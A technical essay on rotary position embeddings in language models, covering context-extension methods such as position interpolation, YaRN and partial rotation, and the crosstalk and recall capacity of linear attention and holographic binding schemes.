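A language model trained on short texts usually breaks down on longer ones. Meta trained LLaMA 7B on texts of 2,048 tokens. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's perplexity on books was 7.20 at that length and over 1,000 at 4,096 tokens. Each of the model's attention heads has 64 components, and 23 of them don't complete a turn within 2,048 tokens. In longer texts, these components reach angles that didn't occur in training.

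The two ways to keep the angles of z^m within the trained range are to reduce the exponent m and to change the base vector z. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) make the same division in *YaRN*, where they describe each method by a function g(m) that changes the position and a function h(θ) that changes the frequencies.

### Position interpolation as a fractional power

Suppose a model trained on L tokens has to read L′ tokens, and let s = L′/L. Chen and colleagues replace position m by m/s, so the rotated query becomes

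q ⊙ z^(m/s)

Dividing positions by s is literally fractional power encoding. With s = 8, the tokens at positions 1 and 2 have the codes z^0.125 and z^0.25, although the model was trained only on whole-number powers. The score at offset r becomes S(r/s), which stretches the curve, including the kernel, by a factor of s.

Stretching by a factor of s multiplies the offset of every peak by s. A previous-token head has content phases that make its score peak at an offset of 1, so with s = 8 the peak moves to 8 tokens back. Stretching also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. In a head with 64 components of strength 1 and a base of 10,000, the gap G(1) between the peak and the score one token away is 1.91. Dividing every frequency by 8 reduces it to 0.03, because for small angles the gap is proportional to 1/s². Fine-tuning can move the peaks back by changing the phases of the queries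 or keys, but to restore the gap it would have to greatly increase the magnitudes of the queries and keys.

The measurements fit this account. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 16.1 when stretched to 8,192 tokens and 112 when stretched to 16,384. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, both fell to about 7.1, slightly better than the original model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens. With the same amount of fine-tuning, the stretched models could also find a five-digit number anywhere in texts of up to 32,768 tokens. Fine-tuning on longer texts without interpolation extended this range only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens, even after 10,000 steps.

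Results on short texts show signs of blurring. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, accuracy fell from 76.1 percent to 73.2, 69.8 and 64.7 as the context window grew to 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ may require close attention to word order. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell only from 78.9 to 77.2. However, fine-tuning the 8,192-token model on different text raised its BoolQ score from 73.2 to 75.5, so the choice of data explains part of the loss.

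Chen and colleagues also prove that scores at fractional offsets behave well. Such a score differs from a straight line between the scores at the two nearest whole numbers by at most

d · max|w_c| / (32 ln b)

They call this about 600 times smaller than the bound for extrapolation, but that bound is the very loose one from *RoFormer*. No score can exceed (d/2) · max|w_c| at any offset, and the factor is about 147 relative to this simpler limit.

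They illustrate the danger of extrapolation by fitting a curve whose values stay roughly between −1 and 1 up to 2,048 tokens and then exceed 8,000. Such a curve needs very large content products that cancel each other within the training length. Penalising large coefficients in the fit brought the later values back to a normal size. The example shows what the formula permits, but trained heads may behave very differently.

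### A larger base and YaRN

Interpolation slows the fast components as much as the slow ones, although the fast ones have already been through many full turns in training. A 2023 online post by a user called bloc97 proposed raising the base instead:

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

Raising the base divides each frequency θ_c by s^((c−1)/(N−1)), where N is the number of components. The fastest component keeps its frequency, and the slowest has its frequency divided by s. Each element of the old base vector z is now raised to a different power, so the new position codes aren't powers of z. For s = 8 and 128 coordinates, the base rises from 10,000 to about 82,700, and the kernel falls by about 0.20 for every tenfold increase in distance instead of 0.25.

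YaRN sets the change separately for each component, according to how many turns ρ_c it makes within the training length:

θ′_c = (1 − γ_c) θ_c/s + γ_c θ_c

For LLaMA, γ_c is 1 for components that make more than 32 turns, 0 for those that make less than one turn, and (ρ_c − 1)/31 for the rest. At 2,048 tokens, this leaves the 17 fastest components unchanged and fully interpolates the 23 slowest. YaRN also multiplies all rotated queries and keys by 0.1 ln s + 1. With s = 8, this multiplies every score by about 1.46 and makes the softmax sharper.

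The table compares the calculated lead G(1) with perplexities that Peng and colleagues measured on mathematical texts. They used LLaMA 7B with s = 8 and no fine-tuning. "By parts" is YaRN without the larger scores.

| Method | G(1), 64 components | Perplexity at 2,048 tokens | Perplexity at 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.91 | 4.05 | not given |
| Position interpolation | 0.03 | above 10 | above 10 |
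| Larger base | 1.60 | 4.64 | above 10 |
| By parts | 1.90 | 4.98 | 5.79 |
| YaRN | 1.90, before enlarging the scores | 4.37 | 3.33 |

The kernel correctly predicts that interpolation does the most damage at the original length, but wrongly predicts that the by-parts method does better there than a larger base. Enlarging the attention scores lowers perplexity from 4.98 to 4.37, so attention that is too evenly spread evidently causes much of the by-parts method's damage, and the kernel doesn't measure this spread.

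The larger base fails at 16,384 tokens because only the slowest component slows down by the full factor of 8. The fastest of the 23 components that never completed a turn in training slows down by a factor of about 3.9, so at the new length it reaches about twice its largest angle in training. Such a component stays within its old range only if its frequency shrinks by a factor of at least s. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) argues that this holds for any method that adjusts a trained model, and adds that the compression itself shifts attention weights at long distances.

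After 400 steps of fine-tuning with s = 16, interpolation still had a perplexity of 5.70 at 2,048 tokens, compared with 4.39 for the larger base and 4.19 for YaRN. At 32,768 tokens, perplexity was 3.57 for interpolation, 8.49 for the larger base and 2.77 for YaRN. Peng and colleagues then extended Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens in 600 steps. The extended model found a hidden number 99.4 percent of the time, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 43.8 to 41.7.

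### Whole-number wavelengths

Wang, Kobyzev and colleagues (2024), in *Resonance RoPE*, round each component's wavelength, its period in tokens, to the nearest whole number:

θ′_c = 2π / round(2π/θ_c)

The fastest component then turns once every 6 tokens instead of every 6.28, and each component's kernel repeats exactly, like the kernels VSA researchers use for weekdays. The purpose is to avoid angles that did not occur in training. If a component's wavelength is shorter than the training length, every later position repeats an angle from training. Wang and colleagues prove this, and it follows from the exact repetition.

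The components repeat at different intervals. In a 64-coordinate head, the four fastest have wavelengths of 6, 8, 11 and 15 tokens and realign every 1,320 tokens. In Llama 2, the components with wavelengths shorter than the training length realign only after more than 7 × 10^51 tokens. The kernel as a whole hardly changes, which gives no reason to expect much effect on how well a head separates positions.

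Wang and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of 64 numbers and tested them on 256. Each new number was the sum, modulo 17, of four earlier ones. All three versions of the task used the three preceding numbers and differed only in where the fourth came from. The table shows the percent accuracy at the new positions.

| Place of the fourth number | RoPE | With rounding | YaRN | YaRN with rounding |
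|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the other three | 65.3 | 62.6 | 95.9 | 98.3 |
| Start of the sequence | 69.6 | 75.3 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| A distance that grows with length | 18.0 | 29.8 | 33.7 | 48.5 |

The gains in the last row are surprisingly large. Even without rounding, the fastest component at any later position is within about 0.08 radians of an angle it took during the 64 training positions. The binding account doesn't explain why closing such small gaps should help so much. Adding rounding to YaRN raised the average on a set of long-text tasks by only 0.2 to 1.0 points in Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Rounding also doesn't help the components that don't complete a full turn within the training length, to which Wang and colleagues attribute the loss in the first row.

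### Why slow components lose content

Slow components carry much of the content in trained models, but they still rotate. If the slowest frequency is 1/b, the slowest component makes about two full turns over 128,000 tokens with a base of 10,000, and about a twenty-fifth of a turn with a base of 500,000. A quarter turn reduces a perfect match to zero, and beyond that the match lowers the token's score. A larger base only moves this point further out, from about 15,700 tokens with a base of 10,000 to about 785,000 with a base of 500,000.

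Theorem 6.1 of *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* shows that, in a long enough text, a head with a single component can't keep a chosen token's attention weight arbitrarily close to 1 at every position. The rotation eventually comes arbitrarily close to every angle, so moving the tokens around can make the chosen token's score negative or another token's score positive. Once another token has a higher score, the chosen token's weight is at most one half.

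Barbero and colleagues prove only this case, and justify the restriction by noting that the content in a head is often concentrated on one frequency. The result extends to any number of rotating components by the score formula. Over a long text, each cosine averages to zero, and so does their sum. Unless a pair's score is zero at every offset, it must therefore be negative at some offsets and positive at others. Some arrangement of the tokens then gives the target a lower score than a competitor. This argument assumes that moving a token doesn't change its query or key, which is true in the first layer but not in deeper ones. The text needed could also be far longer than any a model will read.

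### Leaving components unrotated

The escape is a component with a frequency of zero. Its phasor is 1 at every position, so binding leaves the content as it was, and its contribution to the score is the same at every distance. Barbero and colleagues propose p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the components. If the content products all equal 1, the kernel is

K(r) = (1 − p) + (1/N) Σ cos(rθ_c)

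where the sum covers only the rotating components. With p = 0.75, a quarter of the match survives at any distance.

Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch on texts of 8,192 tokens, once on Wikipedia and once on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table shows perplexity on held-out text.

| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
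| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.25 | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.75 | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated instead | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |

With p = 0.75, perplexity was 0.5 percent lower than RoPE's on Wikipedia and practically the same on FlanV2. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so the gain might be due to chance. The results do show that a quarter of the components can stop rotating without noticeably raising perplexity. Barbero and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test the main expected benefit, better retrieval in much longer texts.

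The last row fits poorly with the account of previous-token heads. A Gemma head without its fastest quarter of frequencies keeps only about 1 percent of G(1), yet the model trained without them from the start did slightly better than standard RoPE on Wikipedia. Such a model evidently separates neighbouring tokens in other ways, perhaps through longer queries and keys or the causal mask. Position interpolation may therefore be harmful mainly because it changes the frequencies after the model has learned to rely on them.

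*Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) finds that rotating as little as 10 percent of the coordinates can match full RoPE in training speed and final loss, depending on the architecture and text length. Models that rotated a smaller fraction, or none, learned more slowly and sometimes had sudden jumps in loss.

*CoPE* (2026) makes the transition gradual. It gives each component a weight that is 1 down to a chosen frequency θ_start and then falls smoothly to 0 at the slowest frequency θ_min:

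½ [1 + cos(π (θ_start − θ_c)/(θ_start − θ_min))]

The argument is that an abrupt cut-off in the frequencies causes ripples in the kernel at long distances, as in the sinc kernel, and that a smooth cut-off suppresses them. Whether this works depends on whether the weights that smooth the cut-off multiply each component's contribution or its frequency. Reducing the contribution to zero removes the component from the kernel, but reducing the frequency to zero leaves a constant part that doesn't decay. *CoPE* describes the implementation as a change to the initial frequencies, which suggests that the constant part remains. *LeRoPE* (2026) instead makes the frequencies learnable and reports better language modelling.

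Recent models have adopted partial rotation. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists p-RoPE among its measures for long contexts. In the 31-billion-parameter version, 50 of the 60 layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. The other 10 attend to the whole text and use p-RoPE, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. In the documentation of *gemma4_rope* for vLLM, a program for running language models, the rotating coordinates keep the frequencies they would have if the full head rotated, and the remaining frequencies are set to zero, so the components that would have rotated slowest don't rotate at all. Ordinary partial rotation instead spreads the whole range of frequencies over the coordinates that rotate.

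A third-party implementation, *rlx-gemma 0.2.6*, gives the whole-text layers a base of 1,000,000 and heads of 512 coordinates, and rotates a quarter of each head's components, 64 of 256. The slowest rotating component completes a turn in about 188 tokens, although the model reads up to 256,000. For constant content, the kernel settles near 0.75 instead of falling towards zero. These layers can match content at any distance, but they can determine a long distance only by combining the angles of components that have all turned many times.

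Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also rotates a quarter of each head, according to *pipelines.architectures.qwen3 5*, Modular's documentation for another program that runs models. Every fourth layer uses standard attention, and the rest use linear attention, which stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed amount of memory.

### Bounds on the base

*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* derives limits on the base b from signal processing. For a context of L tokens, a model with T layers and a required similarity ε, the limits are

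b > L/(2π)

b ≥ L/arccos(ε)

b ≥ L/arccos(ε^(1/T))

b < 1/ε_mach

where ε_mach is the relative precision of the computer's numbers. For the common 32-bit format, the last limit is about 8.4 million.

The first limit is meant to keep positions distinguishable by preventing the slowest component from completing a full turn. But when this component returns to its starting angle, the others generally don't. With a base of 10,000, the paper reports an almost perfect match between positions 0 and 62,832. A single component with frequency 1/10,000 does match almost perfectly at that distance, but the kernel of all the components is close to zero.

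In the score formula, the second limit means that content in the slowest component must keep at least a fraction ε of its match over the whole context. For ε = 0.95 and 128,000 tokens, the base must be at least about 403,000. Llama 3.1 8B satisfies this with its base of 500,000.

The third limit assumes that the loss multiplies from layer to layer. With 32 layers, it raises the minimum for the same context to about 2.3 million, and Llama 3.1 8B falls far short of that. The score formula doesn't support this assumption, because each layer forms new queries and keys and rotates them by the same position codes, and the rotated vectors don't pass to the next layer.

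The paper checks its limits against existing models and classes LLaMA 7B, Llama 2 7B and Baichuan2 7B as "Unstable" at their training lengths. It says these models still perform normally because benchmarks hide the gradual loss of position. It also treats YaRN as a compression of positions, although YaRN keeps g(m) = m and changes the frequencies. For the DeepSeek models, the paper multiplies the base by YaRN's scale factor, which is only an approximation.

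The upper limit has a similar problem. The paper argues that beyond it, the slowest component rotates too little from one token to the next for the computer to register. But 32-bit numbers can represent angles far smaller than one ten-millionth of a radian. Rounding error grows with the size of the angle, so in a text of a million tokens the fast components lose precision first, with errors of up to a few hundredths of a radian. If the slowest components did stop rotating, the result would be close to p-RoPE, which Gemma 4 uses on purpose.

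## Adding bound vectors together in linear attention and holographic memories

In Plate's memory, unbinding any pair from the sum brings in interference from the other pairs. VSA researchers call this interference crosstalk. Ordinary attention avoids it by keeping each key separate.

The values still mix in the head's output, but only after the exponential in the softmax has widened the gaps between scores. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate the resulting noise in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, for random keys and values and a query equal to one of the keys. With 64 coordinates and T stored tokens, the noise has about T/e^14 times the power (squared length) of the signal, which is less than 1 percent for 10,000 tokens. The drawback is memory use, since the head has to store a key and a value for every token.

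### One state for all tokens

Linear attention omits the exponential, so the weight of each value is simply its score. The head can then add up its keys and values before any query arrives. Su and colleagues pointed out that RoPE works here too. Leaving out normalisation, the head keeps one vector for each component c:

M_c = Σ_n v_n · conj(k_(n,c) z_c^n)

A query at position m reads all of them at once:

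o_m = Re Σ_c q_c z_c^m M_c = Σ_n S_n v_n

Here S_n is the ordinary RoPE score of the query with key n. With 64 components and 128-coordinate values, the state has 16,384 real numbers, regardless of the text's length.

This state uses FHRR binding to attach position codes to the keys, but it uses an outer product to bind each key to its value. Plate's convolution was meant to compress that outer product.

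Movahedi and colleagues show that one can also leave the keys unrotated and multiply the whole state by z once per token. A key stored r tokens ago has then been multiplied by z^r. Each multiplication adds one to the relative position of every stored item, just as a single binding shifts a whole function.

### Signal and noise

Suppose that every key component has length one and an independent random phase, and that the values are random vectors of length one. The head has stored T tokens, and the query matches one of them exactly, with its phases set for that token's offset. With N components, the target's score is N. Every other score is a sum of N cosines of random angles, with mean zero and variance N/2. The output is

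o = N v_target + Σ_others ε_n v_n

where ε_n stands for these random scores. The signal has power N² and the noise has an average power of (T − 1)N/2, so

noise power / signal power = (T − 1)/(2N) = (T − 1)/d

The squared length of the noise grows in proportion to the number of tokens and shrinks in proportion to the number of components. Zhong and colleagues get the same result, about T/d, for Gaussian keys without positions. Rotation doesn't change this result, because a random phase is still random after a rotation. In a head with 64 components, the noise is as long as the signal at 129 tokens and 2.8 times as long at 1,000.

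Position weakens the signal if the query matches the target's content but not its offset. The target's score is then N·K(r), and the noise ratio rises by a factor of 1/K(r)². With 64 components and a base of 10,000, this factor is about 4 for a target 100 tokens back and about 39 at 1,000 tokens.

Training could improve on random keys by making them perpendicular, but this improvement is limited. According to *TANSAR* (2026), which studies memories that sum outer products, the average noise ratio for any T keys of length one is at least T/d − 1. Rotation doesn't change a key's length, so the limit applies to RoPE with any frequencies. With 128 coordinates, 100 keys can be chosen so that they don't interfere, but for 1,280 keys the ratio is at least 9, only slightly better than the 10 for random keys.

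### How many pairs one can identify

A clean-up step can find the right value even when the noise is longer than the signal. The noise spreads over all D coordinates of the value, so only about 1/D of its power points toward any one candidate. With V candidate values, errors become common at around

T = d · D / (2 ln V)

*TANSAR* quotes this limit for random keys with D = d, and warns that it does not hold for correlated keys. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) also finds that the capacity of an attention state changes by a factor of d, depending on what the readout must do.

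The linear attention state holds d · D real numbers, and FHRR has the same limit per stored real number. Unbinding one pair from a sum of T bound pairs, each with n phasors, leaves T − 1 noise terms. Each is as long as the value, so the noise ratio is T − 1 regardless of n. The noise terms' combined similarity to a wrong candidate has a standard deviation of √((T − 1)/2n), so errors become common at T = 2n/(2 ln V), where 2n is the number of real numbers needed to store n complex ones. Linear attention stores more pairs than a single FHRR vector because its state is a table.

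The raw outputs differ much more. With 65 pairs stored in 4,096 real numbers, the noise ratio is 1 for a 64-by-64 table and 64 for an FHRR vector. A network could perhaps use the table's output directly, but the FHRR output is useless without clean-up.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how many key-value pairs trained models can recall. The models read a list of random pairs and then had to give the value for each key. Linear attention recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state when the vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, half of them values, and one for every 36 when the vocabulary was four times larger. The formula gives 17 and 19 numbers per pair, if values again make up half the larger vocabulary. It overestimates capacity by a factor of about two, but it predicts the small effect of vocabulary size well.

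Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as one would expect from accumulating noise. The size of the state mattered much more than its shape or the number of parameters. From these results, Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that a single layer as large as those in their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. Given 4,096 pairs, plain linear attention recalled 3,018. DeltaNet, which corrects what the memory already returns for a key instead of just adding the new pair, recalled 3,442.

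None of these linear models rotates its keys. Rotation does not enlarge the state or change the noise from random keys, so the same scaling should hold with RoPE, but this is an inference from the formula.

### Recent models with rotations

Movahedi and colleagues added RoPE to gated linear attention, which multiplies its state by a decay factor at every token. On small synthetic tests, accuracy rose from 87.3 to 92.6 percent for recall from the context and from 87.6 to 91.9 percent for recall among irrelevant tokens. The state stayed the same size, so the gain probably comes from using it better. For example, rotation helps a head link a value to the key just before it. In a language model with 370 million parameters, RoPE slightly worsened average perplexity, from 20.78 to 21.42.

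They also argue that a rotating state needs decay. One possible reason, based on the noise formula, is that decay limits the total noise. If the state shrinks by 1 percent per token, old tokens fade, and the noise never exceeds that of about 50 full-strength tokens. With 128 coordinates, the noise ratio for a matching token 50 places back is then about 1, compared with 78 for a text of 10,000 tokens without decay. But for a token 500 places back the ratio is about 9,000, so distant recall is practically impossible unless the model can switch the decay off.

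Mamba-3 is a state-space model, a close relative of linear attention. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that its complex-valued state is equivalent to rotary embedding with angles that depend on the input. Each token contributes its own angles, and the rotation between two tokens is the sum of the angles along the way. When the model reads a string of bits, a component can therefore make half a turn at every 1 and stay still at every 0, so its phase shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Mamba-3 solves this parity task perfectly, but fails when its rotation is removed or replaced with ordinary RoPE.

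Recall improved less consistently. On two tests of extracting details from documents, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters scored 48.9 and 58.4 percent. Mamba-2, which doesn't rotate, scored 30.7 and 23.7, and Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and 23.4. Mamba-3 found a number hidden in 2,048 tokens of text 95.4 percent of the time, against 53.8 for Mamba-2, but it has other changes besides rotation. Lahoti and colleagues raised the document scores to 58.5 and 65.9 by using one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers, so keeping some keys separate helped far more on these tests than rotating a summed state.

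Weak recall can come from training as well as from crosstalk. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave language models a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by its copy. A model with ordinary attention predicted 95.4 percent of the copied tokens correctly, and DeltaNet predicted 56 percent. After fine-tuning on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8 percent on passages of 4,096 tokens with the same state size, so ordinary language training had left much of its capacity unused.

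The fine-tuned models also failed differently on longer passages. The ordinary attention model, which uses RoPE, dropped from perfect copying at 4,096 tokens to 3 percent at 8,192. DeltaNet declined gradually, to 62 percent at 16,384. Rotation angles not seen in training can make a model fail abruptly, whereas a fixed state fills up slowly.

### Two designs built from binding

The Hrrformer, from *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, uses Plate's binding for keys and values too. It adds up the bound pairs into one vector and unbinds this sum with each query:

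β = Σ_i k_i ⊛ v_i

v̂_t = q_t† ⊛ β

where q_t† is the exact inverse of the query. The cosine between v̂_t and the original value v_t becomes a score, and a softmax over all positions turns the scores into weights. The output at position t is v_t times its weight. Using v̂_t directly gave no better accuracy than random guessing, as the noise ratio of T − 1 would suggest.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the softmax removes only noise that is equal for every candidate. The paper relies on this property to argue that the softmax removes crosstalk, but crosstalk generally differs from one candidate to the next. Cosines also lie between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another, and the softmax can't pick out one item from thousands.

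The Hrrformer nevertheless classified malware files more accurately than the other models compared, in sequences of up to 131,072 bytes. On a standard set of long-sequence tasks, it processed 28 times as many examples per second as the fastest earlier method. If the vectors were random and had 512 elements, the right value would have a cosine of only 0.003 with the unbound vector at 131,072 bytes, while cosines between unrelated vectors would be around 0.04. The model therefore probably classifies malware from overall patterns in the file rather than by retrieving individual pairs.

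*Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (GHRR) replaces each phasor with a small unitary matrix. Binding multiplies the matrices, so order matters. With 1 × 1 matrices, GHRR is the same as FHRR. In the paper's capacity test, each item was made of four bound vectors and 900 numbers in total. FHRR could bundle 83 items and still recognise them, while GHRR with 4 × 4 matrices could bundle 299. The difference nearly disappeared when no two items had the same parts in a different order, so FHRR's lower capacity here comes from its commutative binding.

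GHRR reproduces attention by giving up superposition. It multiplies the matrix for token j by a position matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in row j, column j. This puts each token in its own row, so the tokens don't interfere. Multiplying the query matrix by the conjugate transpose of the key matrix then gives a table of scores. A 4 × 4 matrix has room for only four tokens, and any more would overlap.

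In a small language model, this mechanism lowered perplexity from 29.16 to about 27.5 on WikiText-2 and from 94.78 to about 91.5 on Penn Treebank. Random position matrices did as well as trained ones. The baseline was the original transformer design, so the result doesn't show how GHRR compares with RoPE.

### Binding real embeddings

All these estimates assume random content. Leonhart (2026), in *Sutra*, tested binding on word and protein vectors from existing embedding models. Sutra is a programming language built on such vectors. Unlike RoPE, its "rotation" multiplies by a random orthogonal matrix that is generated for each role and mixes all coordinates. Unbinding multiplies by the transpose. The paper compares this method with multiplying real vectors element by element.

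Leonhart bundled several role-filler pairs, unbound each filler and looked for its best match among 84 candidates. The table shows the percentage of correct matches. The last column is a new calculation of the percentage expected for random vectors.

| Embedding model (coordinates) | Mean subtracted | Product, 8 pairs | Rotation, 8 pairs | Rotation, 48 pairs | Random vectors, 48 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
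| nomic-embed-text (768) | yes | 87.5 | 100 | 93.3 | about 93 |
| all-minilm (384) | no | 7.5 | 100 | 42.3 | about 65 |
| mxbai-embed-large (1,024) | no | 2.5 | 100 | 72.1 | about 98 |
| ESM-2, proteins (320) | yes | 28.7 | 100 | 44.2 | about 56 |

Rotation is clearly better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the operation, because each rotation is random whereas the product apparently uses the role's own embedding. Multiplying by that embedding a second time doesn't undo the binding, because it leaves each element of the filler multiplied by the square of the role's corresponding element. For Gaussian elements and k pairs, the result should have a cosine similarity of 1/√(k + 2) with the right filler, or 0.316 for eight pairs. Leonhart measured 0.307 with nomic-embed-text.

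This loss is small, since rotation only reaches 0.354. The larger problem is that embeddings resemble one another. With all-minilm at 48 pairs, the product's cosine with the right filler was 0.294, twice what the formula gives, yet accuracy was only 1.7 percent. Most of that similarity must be common to all the candidates. Subtracting the mean removes some of this shared similarity, which probably explains much of the product's better result on nomic-embed-text.

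The gap between 100 percent and 7.5 percent for all-minilm is therefore weak evidence against FHRR or RoPE. Multiplying by phasors also rotates a vector and can be undone exactly. Random phasors as roles might do nearly as well as random matrices if the content is spread evenly over the components, but Leonhart didn't test them. If the content is concentrated in a few components, phasors leave it there, while a random matrix spreads it out.

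RoPE's phasors aren't random, and in linear attention the learned keys act as the roles. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) predicts crosstalk from the sum of the squared similarities between keys. If every pair of keys has a similarity of 0.3, each stored token adds 0.09 to the noise ratio, compared with 0.008 for random keys with 128 coordinates, so about 11 other tokens produce as much noise as signal. RoPE reduces the similarity between such keys only slowly as the distance between their positions grows.

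Ordinary attention handles tightly clustered keys, like those of Qwen3-8B, much better than linear attention does, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax weights. In linear attention, the same addition would mix every stored value into the output.

Learned keys can also interfere less than random ones. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) hid one distinctive sentence among about 120 filler sentences and examined the keys after subtracting their mean. In every layer of both models tested, the filler keys lay more within the 16 directions of greatest variation than the hidden sentence's keys. The difference was 11 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 21 in a linear-attention model. A query that avoids those directions would pick up less noise from the filler than the random-key formula predicts.
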